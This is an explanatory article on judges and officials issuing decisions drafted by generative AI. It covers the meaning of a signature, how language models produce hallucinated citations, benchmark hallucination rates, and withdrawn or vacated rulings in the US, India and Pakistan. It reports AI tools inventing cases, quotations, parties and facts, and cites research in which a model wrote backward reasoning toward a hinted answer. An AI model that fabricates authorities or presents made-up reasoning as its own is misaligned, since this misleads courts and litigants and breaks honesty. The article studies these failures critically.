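# Judges and officials issuing decisions drafted by generative AI

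## What a signed decision certifies and how AI text gets into one

Since 2023, judges, prosecutors and agency staff in several countries have signed decisions containing text written by generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces new text in answer to a written request. An AI draft is the text of a decision, or of the reasons for it, written wholly or largely by such software. Some of the signed decisions cite court cases that do not exist, and some describe parties or facts that are not in the case file. Others may contain no errors, and then people outside the judge's office will probably never learn that AI wrote the text.

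How much AI drafting matters depends on what a signature on a decision is supposed to mean. The signature has never meant that the signer wrote every word.

### What the signature vouches for

A judge who signs a judgment, or an official who signs a ruling on a benefit, a tax bill or a visa, vouches that they considered the case, reached the result and adopt the reasons given. The best-known statement of this principle comes from *Morgan v. United States*, a 1936 dispute over livestock-market fees set by the Secretary of Agriculture, in which the US Supreme Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Examiners could still take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, so long as the officer who decided also weighed it. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court added that the Secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision, so outsiders mostly have to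 trust that the signer did what the signature certifies.

If someone or something other than the signer decided the substance, the decision is a delegated judgment. The outcome may still be correct, but the signature gives a false impression of how it was reached.

Reasons are the written explanation of facts, law and inference that a judge or official gives for a decision. Juries usually give none, and busy trial judges decide many motions in a single line. Lawyers usually defend legal requirements to give reasons on three grounds. Reasons tell the losing side why it lost. They let an appeal court see what the judge did and whether it was wrong. They also discipline the decision-maker, because a judge sometimes cannot justify in writing a conclusion that seemed right at the hearing. American judges say such an opinion "won't write".

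An AI draft affects these purposes unevenly. It may well give the loser a clear explanation, and an appeal court can check it for legal error, but neither can be sure that it states the judge's actual reasons. The discipline that comes from writing a decision is at greater risk, because someone who only reads a finished text gets a weaker version of it at best. This was already true of the many judges who sign what their staff write.

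### Who wrote decisions before AI

American judges commonly employ law clerks, often recent graduates who stay for a year or two. In many chambers (a judge's office, including clerks and interns), the judge tells a clerk how a case should be decided, the clerk writes the first draft, and the judge edits it lightly or heavily. Agencies delegate more of the writing. At the US Social Security Administration, a judge who has heard a disability claim can send instructions to a staff writer, who writes the decision using standard paragraphs. At France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, one member drafts a decision before the public hearing.

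The parties' lawyers also draft text that judges sign. Many US trial courts expect a lawyer who files a motion to attach a proposed order, and after a trial the judge may ask the winning side to write the findings of fact. This is uncontroversial for an order that moves a deadline. But in a contested ruling, the winning side's lawyer writes the court's official reasons for the outcome, and appeal courts have long criticized judgments copied from one side's papers.

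All this is tolerable mostly because of the people involved. A clerk has read the file, can say where something in the draft came from, and can report back that the reasoning does not hold. A lawyer who drafts an order owes duties to the court and has an opponent who will read it. These safeguards sometimes fail, and a reader of the published decision has little way to tell how well they worked. They also depend on somebody having looked up the authorities, and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can produce a page of citations without looking anything up.

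### How a language model writes a legal passage

Suppose a clerk pastes both sides' arguments into an AI tool and asks for a paragraph denying a motion to dismiss, with citations. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the model, a very large set of numbers fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation until the paragraph is complete. This process doesn't require searching a law library, although some products add a search.

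Language models can plan ahead as they write. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers saw this when they traced the computations inside one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhymed couplet, it chose a rhyming word before starting the second line, then wrote the line to end on that word. A model can presumably write a legal paragraph toward a conclusion in the same way.

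Citations are harder for a language model to get right than the prose around them. An American case citation gives two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page number, the court and the year, in a fixed order. This format appears so often in training text that the model reproduces it without error. But the volume and page number for a given case are arbitrary, so learning other citations doesn't help the model predict them.

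*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses arbitrary facts of this sort, using birthdays. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, but none gave the right title or year. These answers were hallucinations, meaning false content that a generative AI system states as if it were fact. The legal equivalent is a fabricated authority, which is a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist or does not say what the document claims.

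Their argument starts from an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods, and sort them. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that the model's rate of false statements, when it writes freely, obeys

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

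Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, a gap that is expected to be small after the first stage of training. For a birthday the ratio is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions the date, the sorter can do no better than a coin flip, so its error approaches one half and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%. A related result is that if a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage.

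This applies fairly directly to case law. A landmark ruling appears in thousands of documents, and a model will usually cite it correctly, but an unremarkable trial-court ruling on a point of procedure may appear in only one or two. A model is therefore most likely to invent material when it cites obscure cases, which a judge would not expect to recognise.

Later training is supposed to teach the model to admit ignorance, but it only partly succeeds. Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores train the model to guess. Developers also adjust models using human raters' preferences, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

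Anthropic's researchers also found one way the training fails. The Claude model they studied declines to answer by default, but an internal signal for familiar names switches that default off. Sometimes the signal activates for a familiar name about which the model has no other information, and the model produces an invented answer. By activating the signal artificially, the researchers got the model to generate, quite consistently, the claim that an unknown man called Michael Batkin plays chess. A citation involving a large insurer or a government department could plausibly trigger the same failure, because the name is familiar from thousands of other cases.

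In practice, how often a model invents things depends a lot on how readily it declines to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input with evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors.

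### Current hallucination rates

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often AI models guess when they don't know the answer. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. One sample question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract. The models get no search tool or documents and are instructed to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

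In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models do far better on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But in late October, Google was still offering both only to selected users.

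The 59% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or between four and five per hundred questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply about 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred, so it gave more correct answers but also several times as many false ones.

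OpenAI's rates have fallen quickly, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Both figures come from an older question set. The current one, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. The change affects comparisons with earlier results, such as the 15% that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported for that model on the older set.

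These are not error rates for legal drafting. A product that searches a case database can copy a citation from a real document, which should reduce errors a good deal. But the test's prompt includes an instruction that declining to answer is better than being wrong, which a clerk in a hurry would probably leave out.

Invented reasoning is harder to catch than an invented citation, which a reader can look up. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, supplying intermediate steps that led to the hint. The experiment involved arithmetic and an older model, so it is only suggestive for law. But a judge who states the result and asks for the reasons is setting a similar task. Clerks get that task every day, and a good clerk will sometimes tell the judge that they can't write a sound opinion supporting the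 result.

### Four routes into a decision

The simplest way for AI text to get into a decision is for a judge or official to ask a chatbot a legal question, or ask it for a draft, and use the answer. Nobody else has to know, and nobody else has to read the text before they sign it.

When a clerk or intern drafts a decision with AI, they may check its output before the judge sees it. They may also pass it on without disclosing its source, and the judge then reviews it as though a trained lawyer had done the research. Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, gave accounts of this kind in 2025 to explain faulty orders they had withdrawn.

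AI text can also enter a decision through a party's filing that the judge trusts. A lawyer or self-represented litigant submits a brief containing a fabricated authority, the other side misses it, and the judge repeats it in a decision that is otherwise the judge's own work. A rule against judges using AI would not prevent this, because nobody in chambers used it.

A judge who adopts a party's proposed order signs the whole document. If the party's lawyer wrote it with generative AI, the court has issued an AI draft that no one at the court asked for. The main safeguard is scrutiny by the opposing party, which may be missing if the case is uncontested or that party has no lawyer.

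All four routes end in signing off, that is, in adopting a draft as one's own decision, with or without checking it.

### The older form of machine advice

Courts used risk scores from statistical tools well before they used machine-generated text. A risk score is a number or category that estimates, for example, the chance that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use, rates defendants on a scale from 1 to 10. Critics of such scores have long worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without their usual scrutiny.

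A judge who receives a risk score of 7 still has to decide what it means for bail or sentence, weigh it against everything else, and put the result into words. The score also remains recognisable as a machine's output, and a defence lawyer who knows about it can challenge it. An AI draft can cover the facts, the law, the inference and the outcome in the form the court will issue, and once the judge signs it, the decision need not show which sentences came from software. But a draft, unlike a bare score, sets out steps that a reader can test one by one.

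Is it easier for a judge or official to sign off on a machine's reasoning when the machine provides a fully reasoned draft rather than a risk score? Is it also harder for anyone, including the signer, to notice that this has happened?

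## Case reports from United States courts

AI errors entered most of the American decisions known to contain them in one of two ways. In two federal courts, a law clerk or an intern used an AI tool and the judge issued the result. In Georgia's state courts, judges signed orders that one side's lawyer appears to have drafted. In the three cases with the fullest record, the losing party found the errors, which affects any estimate of how common such decisions are.

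### The CorMedix opinion

Shareholders of the drug company CorMedix sued it in federal court in New Jersey, claiming it had lied about one of its products. The company filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a lawsuit before the parties gather evidence. Judge Julien Neals denied the motion in an opinion dated June 30, 2025.

The opinion got the results of three earlier cases backwards, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. It cited *Dang v. Amarin Corp.*, a 2024 decision of the same New Jersey court, as applying a doctrine under which judges assume that executives know about problems with their company's main product. The court in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint. The opinion also cited *In re Intelligroup*, from 2007, as holding executives responsible for certifications they had signed,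 but the judge there dismissed the suit too. It attributed the third case, against Verizon, to a New York court in 2021, but the most likely match is a 2025 New Jersey ruling. That ruling also went against the shareholders and never discussed the internal emails for which Neals' opinion cited it.

At least two of these cases are real and correctly named, so checking only that the cited cases exist would not have caught the errors. Finding them required reading the decisions to see how the cases ended.

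All three mistakes helped the winning side, as one would expect if someone had asked a chatbot for authority to support a result already chosen. But the list comes from the losing company's lawyer, who had little reason to look for mistakes that helped the company.

The opinion also contained invented quotations. Several were statements of securities law, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive," bland enough that a specialist could overlook them, and were attributed to decisions in which the words do not appear. Two more were attributed to the defendants, including a supposed announcement by the chief executive that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing." The shareholders had never alleged that anyone made either statement.

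Andrew Lichtman, a partner at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher who represented CorMedix, described all this in a letter to the court on July 22. Lichtman said the company was not asking Neals to reconsider the ruling. The next day, Neals withdrew the opinion as "entered in error" in an entry on the docket, the court's public list of everything filed in a case. Neals's chambers declined to comment.

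Neals gave an explanation three months later in a letter quoted in *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. He said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case "without authorization, without disclosure," and against the policies of both his chambers and the law school. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that he also said the text was an early draft that nobody should have docketed.

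"Legal research" might explain a bad citation, but it is harder to see how it would produce statements falsely attributed to CorMedix's chief executive. Either the intern also asked ChatGPT about the facts of the case, or some of ChatGPT's text went into the draft, or a person made those mistakes unaided.

Other lawyers relied on the opinion during the about three weeks it was public. Shareholders suing a different drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, sent it to their judge as a supplemental authority, a new ruling that supports an argument already made. Outlook's lawyers then had to warn the judge about the inaccuracies, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the notice. Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025) calls this the "nightmare scenario," because lawyers assume a published federal opinion is reliable and have little reason to check its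 quotations.

### The Mississippi restraining order

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order against House Bill 1193, a new state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. Such an order blocks a law for a short time while the judge considers the case.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, vacated (cancelled) a later injunction in the case and gave the case to a different judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports the errors the court listed in Wingate's earlier order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations who had never been parties, and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It attributed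 to the statute four phrases that it does not contain, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias." It also cited written declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist."

The order also claimed, with no evidence, that the law had already caused three colleges or similar institutions to cancel DEI programs. This error was directly relevant to the legal test, because a judge who grants a restraining order has to find that waiting would do serious harm, and cancelled programs would be evidence of harm.

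Anyone with the complaint and the text of the bill could have caught most of Wingate's errors, while catching Neals' errors in New Jersey required checking other courts' decisions.

The state's lawyers filed a motion on July 22 asking the court to clarify the order. Wingate removed the original from the docket and replaced it with a corrected version, backdated to July 20, without explaining why. The state asked him to restore the original to the docket, marked as superseded, but he refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical." The public can still read the first version only because the state had attached a copy to one of its filings, and the appeals court said it was "lucky" to have that copy.

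The Washington Times (2025) reported in August that Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, had also asked Wingate for a public explanation. Wingate gave one in October, in a letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile publicly available information on the docket. He called it "a lapse in human oversight" that the draft had then skipped the usual rounds of review, which include checking citations with software.

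The clerk asked Perplexity about the contents of the case file, and the order got those contents wrong. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, but that may not have helped because most federal court filings are behind a paywall.

Wingate's account implies that the normal review would have caught the errors, but the corrected version casts doubt on that. It still cited a nonexistent case from another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, even though the state had already pointed out a string of serious mistakes and chambers had every reason to check each line. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

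The Senate Judiciary Committee's later summary of the state's complaints lists the parties, the misquoted statute, the unsupported facts and the four unknown individuals, but not fake case law. Chambers appears to have corrected only the errors the state had found.

### The Senate inquiry and the judges' new procedures

Both judges gave their explanations because Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October 2025 asking for them. According to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he asked whether they, their clerks or other court staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered non-public case information into it. Until then, the public had only suspicions and, for the CorMedix opinion, an anonymous source's remark to reporters about "a temporary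 assistant."

Grassley also asked both judges to put their original orders back on the docket. The judges replied that they had posted notices recording the removal. Later readers can learn from a notice that an order was removed, but they cannot study what went wrong without the text.

Both judges said that an early draft had gone out by mistake, but The Washington Times (2025) noted when the letters came out that both had signed the final rulings. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) raised the question of how closely the judges check documents issued under their names. If a signed ruling skipped review, either the judge signed it without reviewing it or somebody else attached the signature. Either can also happen with a draft that a clerk writes unaided, but a clerk wouldn't normally make up 11 plaintiffs.

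The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the different changes the two judges made to their procedures. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft opinion, order and memo, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so the printing requirement should stop a citation like the one that survived in the corrected order. It would also have helped in New Jersey if someone had read the printouts. It does less to prevent invented parties and declarations, because the second reviewer has to check the case file to catch those.

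Neals adopted a written policy that bans clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. Neals' chambers already had a ban, but the emphasis on a written one suggests that staff knew the earlier rule only by word of mouth. A written rule removes the excuse of not knowing about the ban, but an intern who conceals the use of ChatGPT can break it as easily as a spoken one, so the extra review probably matters more.

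Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, said in ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* that most judges would tell their clerks to be very careful with AI and check everything it produces. Neals had forbidden its use, but the errors still reached the docket. The Volokh Conspiracy expects some district judges to add real checks, but not others, who delegate much of their work to clerks. It advises litigants to check any adverse decision for hallucinations, since that costs less than an appeal.

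### Orders drafted by a party's lawyer

On the day Neals issued the CorMedix opinion, the Georgia Court of Appeals decided *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means through a public notice instead of papers delivered to her. The trial court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. After a hearing, the trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

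The appeal court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) notes that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Diana Lynch, the husband's lawyer. Lynch had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing opposing Shahid's request, so the trial judge had at least two chances to look them up, once when that filing arrived and again when the order did.

Shahid raised the problem on appeal, but the husband's brief did not address it. The appeal court counted 11 of the brief's 15 cited cases as either invented or irrelevant to the claim they supported. The brief cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. The appeal court vacated the trial judge's order.

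The appeal court did not report any admissions in Shahid's case. The judges made no finding about "who (or what) inserted the fictitious cases" into the order, and said they could only speculate about whether AI had written the brief. The circumstantial evidence is strong, because lawyers rarely invented case law in such quantity before chatbots. Still, the case is weaker evidence of AI drafting than the two federal cases, where the judges identified the tool and who had used it.

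A Georgia case suggests how easily a party's text can end up in a court's decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) estimated that American courts had already received hundreds of filings with hallucinated citations, but said the case was the first in which its author had seen a court note that a judge had repeated such a citation.

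In March 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court heard an appeal from a murder conviction. *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (Volokh, 2026) relays a Court TV report of the argument. Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that the trial court's order refusing a new trial cited at least five cases that do not exist. At least five more cases did not support the points they were cited for, and three quotations were false. The prosecutor replied that the order she had submitted had since been revised. Peterson answered that the same nonexistent cases were in her initial brief.

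Three months later, the Georgia Court of Appeals criticized another order, which the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted in a suit against Henry County's schools. In the passage quoted in EDRM's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026), the judges list at least one hallucinated case, misquotations, and binding Georgia precedent that the order ignored. The order also cited federal law on motions to dismiss and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. Those last two mistakes could have happened without AI, and a trial judge who read the order with any care should have noticed that it discussed the wrong kind of claim.

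The order in the prosecutor's case is the most worrying of the Georgia orders because it denied a new trial to a person convicted of murder. The written reasons apparently came from the office that had prosecuted the case. Judges have long been criticized for copying one side's papers, and that criticism would apply here even if every citation had been genuine. Because citations were fabricated, outsiders could also see that nobody had checked them.

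In a federal case in California, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge acting as special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), read a brief with invented citations and at first believed they were real. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that he "almost" put them into an order before noticing that some could not be verified. The law firms had to pay $31,100. If Wilner had not noticed, the citations might well have become part of a ruling, and the opposing party would have had to find them there.

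### How many such decisions exist

Nobody can work out a rate from these reports. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a worldwide database of AI hallucinations in legal documents, had nearly 250 cases in August 2025, of which four involved rulings by judges. The Washington Times lists the four as Neals', Wingate's, one from a Georgia state court and one from India. Lawyers' briefs get more scrutiny than judges' opinions, so these counts don't show that judges are more careful. An opponent wants to discredit a brief and a judge may check it, whereas most people who receive an opinion assume it is right, and the winning side has no reason to complain.

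The Administrative Office, which had issued interim guidance on AI to the federal courts in July 2025, told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of judges taking action over suspected AI errors in court filings and did not track such incidents nationally. Newspaper reports sometimes give few details. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) mentions that an Oklahoma judge also admitted to issuing fictitious citations generated by AI. The article gives no name, court or date, and omits who caught the citations and whether the judge, a clerk or a party's lawyer had used the software.

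The number of public cases is a poor guide to the number of AI drafts. For example, if one AI draft in 50 contained a glaring fabrication and one in five of those were exposed, each public case would represent 250 AI drafts. If the rates were one in five and one in two, each would represent ten. These rates are made up, and the case reports don't give the real ones. The fabrication rate should also fall as the tools improve, so fewer embarrassing withdrawals could mean either that judges have given up AI drafts or that the drafts contain fewer mistakes.

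The number of cases from Georgia is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Its trial judges may rely on lawyers' drafts more than judges elsewhere do, or its appellate judges may be more willing to write about the problem since *Shahid*.

The reports establish how the failures happen. AI-assisted text from a clerk or intern can reach the docket with visible factual errors, even in chambers that have several layers of review or ban AI. A judge who never uses AI can adopt an invented citation from a lawyer's filing. In the best-documented cases, the correction depended on an opposing party with the motive and money to read the decision closely. CorMedix was represented by a large law firm and Mississippi by its attorney general. Shahid had to get permission to appeal before any court would consider the point.

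It is much harder to tell whether the AI text affected what the judges decided. Wingate's corrected order removed the invented plaintiffs and declarations but still blocked the Mississippi law, and he later issued a longer-lasting injunction against it. He may have reached his view independently of the clerk's draft, or the draft may have shaped his view and removing the false names may not have undone that influence. The same doubt applies to AI drafts without errors, which seldom appear in case reports.

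## Case reports and court rules in India and Pakistan

In late March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, a judge in India and a judge in Pakistan each asked it about bail and included the answers in their orders. Two later Indian cases resemble the American ones. In each, a decision cited precedents that do not exist, and the public learned of this only because the losing side looked up the citations. India's High Courts, which supervise the trial courts in their states, have responded with rules that vary a good deal in strictness.

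### Two judges who printed their questions

In *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi v. State of Punjab and another* (2023), Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man whom police accused of taking part in a fatal attack with bladed weapons. The order begins with the reasons for refusal. A survivor had named the man, police had recovered a weapon from him, he had a history of attempted-murder cases, and the attackers had shown a cruelty that counted against release.

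In the next section, headed "Post-Reasoning," Chitkara wrote that he had used an AI platform to assess "the worldwide view on bail" in cases of cruelty. He included the question he had typed: "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

ChatGPT answered in two paragraphs. According to the first, the law varies from place to place, but a judge may consider someone charged with a cruel and violent crime dangerous or likely to flee, and so refuse bail or set a very high amount. But according to the second, the presumption of innocence still applies, and a judge might release even a defendant like this one if he posed no risk. The answer cited no case or statute, and was so vague that it could have been used to grant bail about as easily as to refuse it.

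Chitkara added that the reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits and that the trial court should not refer to it. He said it was meant only to give "a broader picture on bail jurisprudence, where cruelty is a factor." By this account ChatGPT contributed nothing to the result, but outsiders cannot verify this. The hearing ended on February 21, almost five weeks before the order, and Chitkara did not say when in that time he asked the question, which concerned a step in his own reasoning. Still, *Bench and Bot* (2025), a post on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, goes too far in citing the case as an example of judges using AI to write judgments, since nothing in the order suggests that ChatGPT drafted the reasons.

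Two days later, a trial judge in Phalia, a town in Pakistan's Punjab province, made much more ambitious use of generative AI. In *The State v. AM (a juvenile)*, Judge Muhammad Amir Munir (2023) granted pre-arrest bail, which protects a suspect from arrest while the case goes on, to a boy of about 13 accused of trying to rape a nine-year-old. Munir gave ten reasons, including the boy's clean record, an unexplained two-day delay in reporting the crime, and signs that a quarrel between the two families had led to the complaint.

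Munir then questioned ChatGPT (GPT-4) to find out whether it could help courts. He printed 18 numbered questions and one unnumbered one, and the exchange takes up about ten pages. He wrote that the decision rested on the "application of traditional judicial mind," not on the answers. Asia News Network's *What a judge’s experiment with ChatGPT-4 tells us about applications for AI* (2023) also reports that the questions came after the order.

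Munir recognized mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT first placed the rules on bail for juveniles in section 12 of a 2018 statute, and Munir pointed out that they are in section 6. The next answer included an apology and the right section number, but it repeated almost word for word the rule earlier attributed to section 12. ChatGPT also gave 12 as the age below which the law presumes that a child cannot commit a crime, until Munir supplied the amended age of 14. Later it produced a rule that could bar pre-arrest bail for juveniles facing serious charges. Munir replied that a different section governed the question and that courts look for ill will by the complainant or the police. ChatGPT's answer again matched his correction, and Munir typed, "You are quite smart at corrections. I am impressed."

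The answers about whether to grant bail mostly followed the wording of the question. When Munir asked whether a court could refuse bail, the answer was yes. When he listed the facts in the boy's favor and asked for help deciding, the answer was that a court might be inclined to grant bail. A tool that responds this way is of little use to a judge who wants an independent check on a view already formed.

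When Munir asked the 2023 chatbot for precedents in which courts had allowed bail, it produced none and replied that it had no access to legal databases. In that respect it did better than the tools in the later cases.

Munir concluded that the answers showed a "correct appreciation of the settled law" in Pakistan. That seems generous, since he had supplied much of the correct law himself. He also looked forward to courts asking whether a chatbot's answers were "in themselves sufficient to make it an order of the court," which Chitkara had not suggested.

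Social media posts and several news outlets soon claimed that ChatGPT had decided the case, which they described as a contract dispute. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site, obtained the order and corrected both claims. Some of the confusion may come from another case, in which Munir refused an injunction in a dispute over a petrol station. Iqbal (2023), in *AI in Pakistani courts of law*, says GPT-4 helped him reach that judgment. In the bail order, Munir mentioned only that he had used the chatbot in a civil matter and found the results interesting. If Iqbal is right, the petrol station case was closer to AI drafting than the bail case was.

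### Four missing precedents in a land dispute

An Indian trial judge used AI in 2025 without announcing it. The case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, is a 2019 property suit in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The trial court had sent an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports on it, to find out whether the disputed plot was part of land that one of the defendants had bought. The defendants objected to his report, accusing him of colluding with the plaintiffs and of working without the government surveyor a higher court had told him to use.

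On August 19, 2025, the trial judge refused to strike out the report, holding that the defendants could raise their objections at trial. She supported this ruling with four precedents that do not exist. The higher courts reproduce one citation with the year 1071, but LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) prints the year as 1971. If the error was in the trial judge's order, then nobody proofread the citation or looked it up.

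The defendants' lawyer told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that the cases could not be found by citation or by the parties' names. In September the High Court ordered the trial judge to explain. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari summarizes her report in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had put the four references it displayed in her order, believing they were genuine. After the High Court asked, she searched the law journals and official databases and could not find the cases. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone and would check citations in future.

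According to the High Court's order, the trial judge said that she had found the false citations herself, and Tilhari accepted her report. Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reported for LiveLaw, a legal news site, that a litigant had cited them to the trial court, which is hard to reconcile with the order. The judge's account is much better evidence, because she had every incentive to blame one of the parties if she could. The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), an interim order of February 27, refers to the trial court "deploying" AI-generated judgments without specifying who had searched for them. The mistake in the LiveLaw report may have arisen from the May hearing it covered, where the judges talked both about parties who rely on AI material and about faulty research "at the judge's end."

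Her explanation covers only the citations, and it is unknown whether the tool also supplied the reasoning around them. Tilhari found that reasoning correct and let the order stand. The Supreme Court, however, said that relying on fake judgments would be misconduct and barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report in the meantime.

### Six false citations and two tribunals

India's National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT) handles corporate insolvency, and the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal (NCLAT) hears appeals from it. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to Pan India Utilities, and Essel Infraprojects guaranteed the loan. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the NCLT in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal did so in August 2024. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended Essel director, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring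 had moved the liability to another company. The NCLAT dismissed the appeal in September 2025.

In the Supreme Court of India, Singh's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, argued that the precedents the NCLT had relied on were fake and probably AI-generated. The judges looked up all six and listed their findings in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). Three of the cases do not exist. Two are real and correctly cited, but the paragraphs attributed to them are invented. The sixth citation leads to a real judgment between different parties, and the paragraph attributed to it is also invented.

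Two of the six cases exist, so checking only for existence would not have flagged them. The NCLAT did not check even that, and it repeated the whole list in its own opinion when it summarized the NCLT's reasoning. According to the Supreme Court, Singh's arguments before the NCLAT concerned the restructuring and a renewed loan letter, so it seems that her side had not yet looked up the cases either, and the citations stood for 22 months.

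The bank told the Supreme Court of India in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the NCLT had found them through its own research. The bank knows what its lawyers cited, but it can only have inferred where the tribunal got the cases, and it had a motive to shift blame away from its own side. The inference is still reasonable, because Singh's lawyers would hardly have cited cases against their own client. The Supreme Court repeated the bank's statement without questioning it.

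The judgment contains no explanation from the NCLT's members or staff. Nobody has publicly established which tool they used, or whether a member or an assistant used it. The evidence of AI use is therefore weaker than in Vijayawada, where the judge admitted it. Still, invented paragraphs under genuine citations are typical of language models.

The Supreme Court of India remarked that courts today implicitly trust lawyers about the precedents they cite. If the bank's affidavit is right, however, the NCLAT's members trusted another tribunal rather than a lawyer, much as the shareholders' lawyers in the Outlook Therapeutics case trusted Judge Neals' opinion. The NCLAT also based its decision on a clause that kept the guarantee in force after a merger, so it may not have needed the precedents. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the bank's application back to the NCLT without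 saying who should win.

### What the courts ban, allow and record

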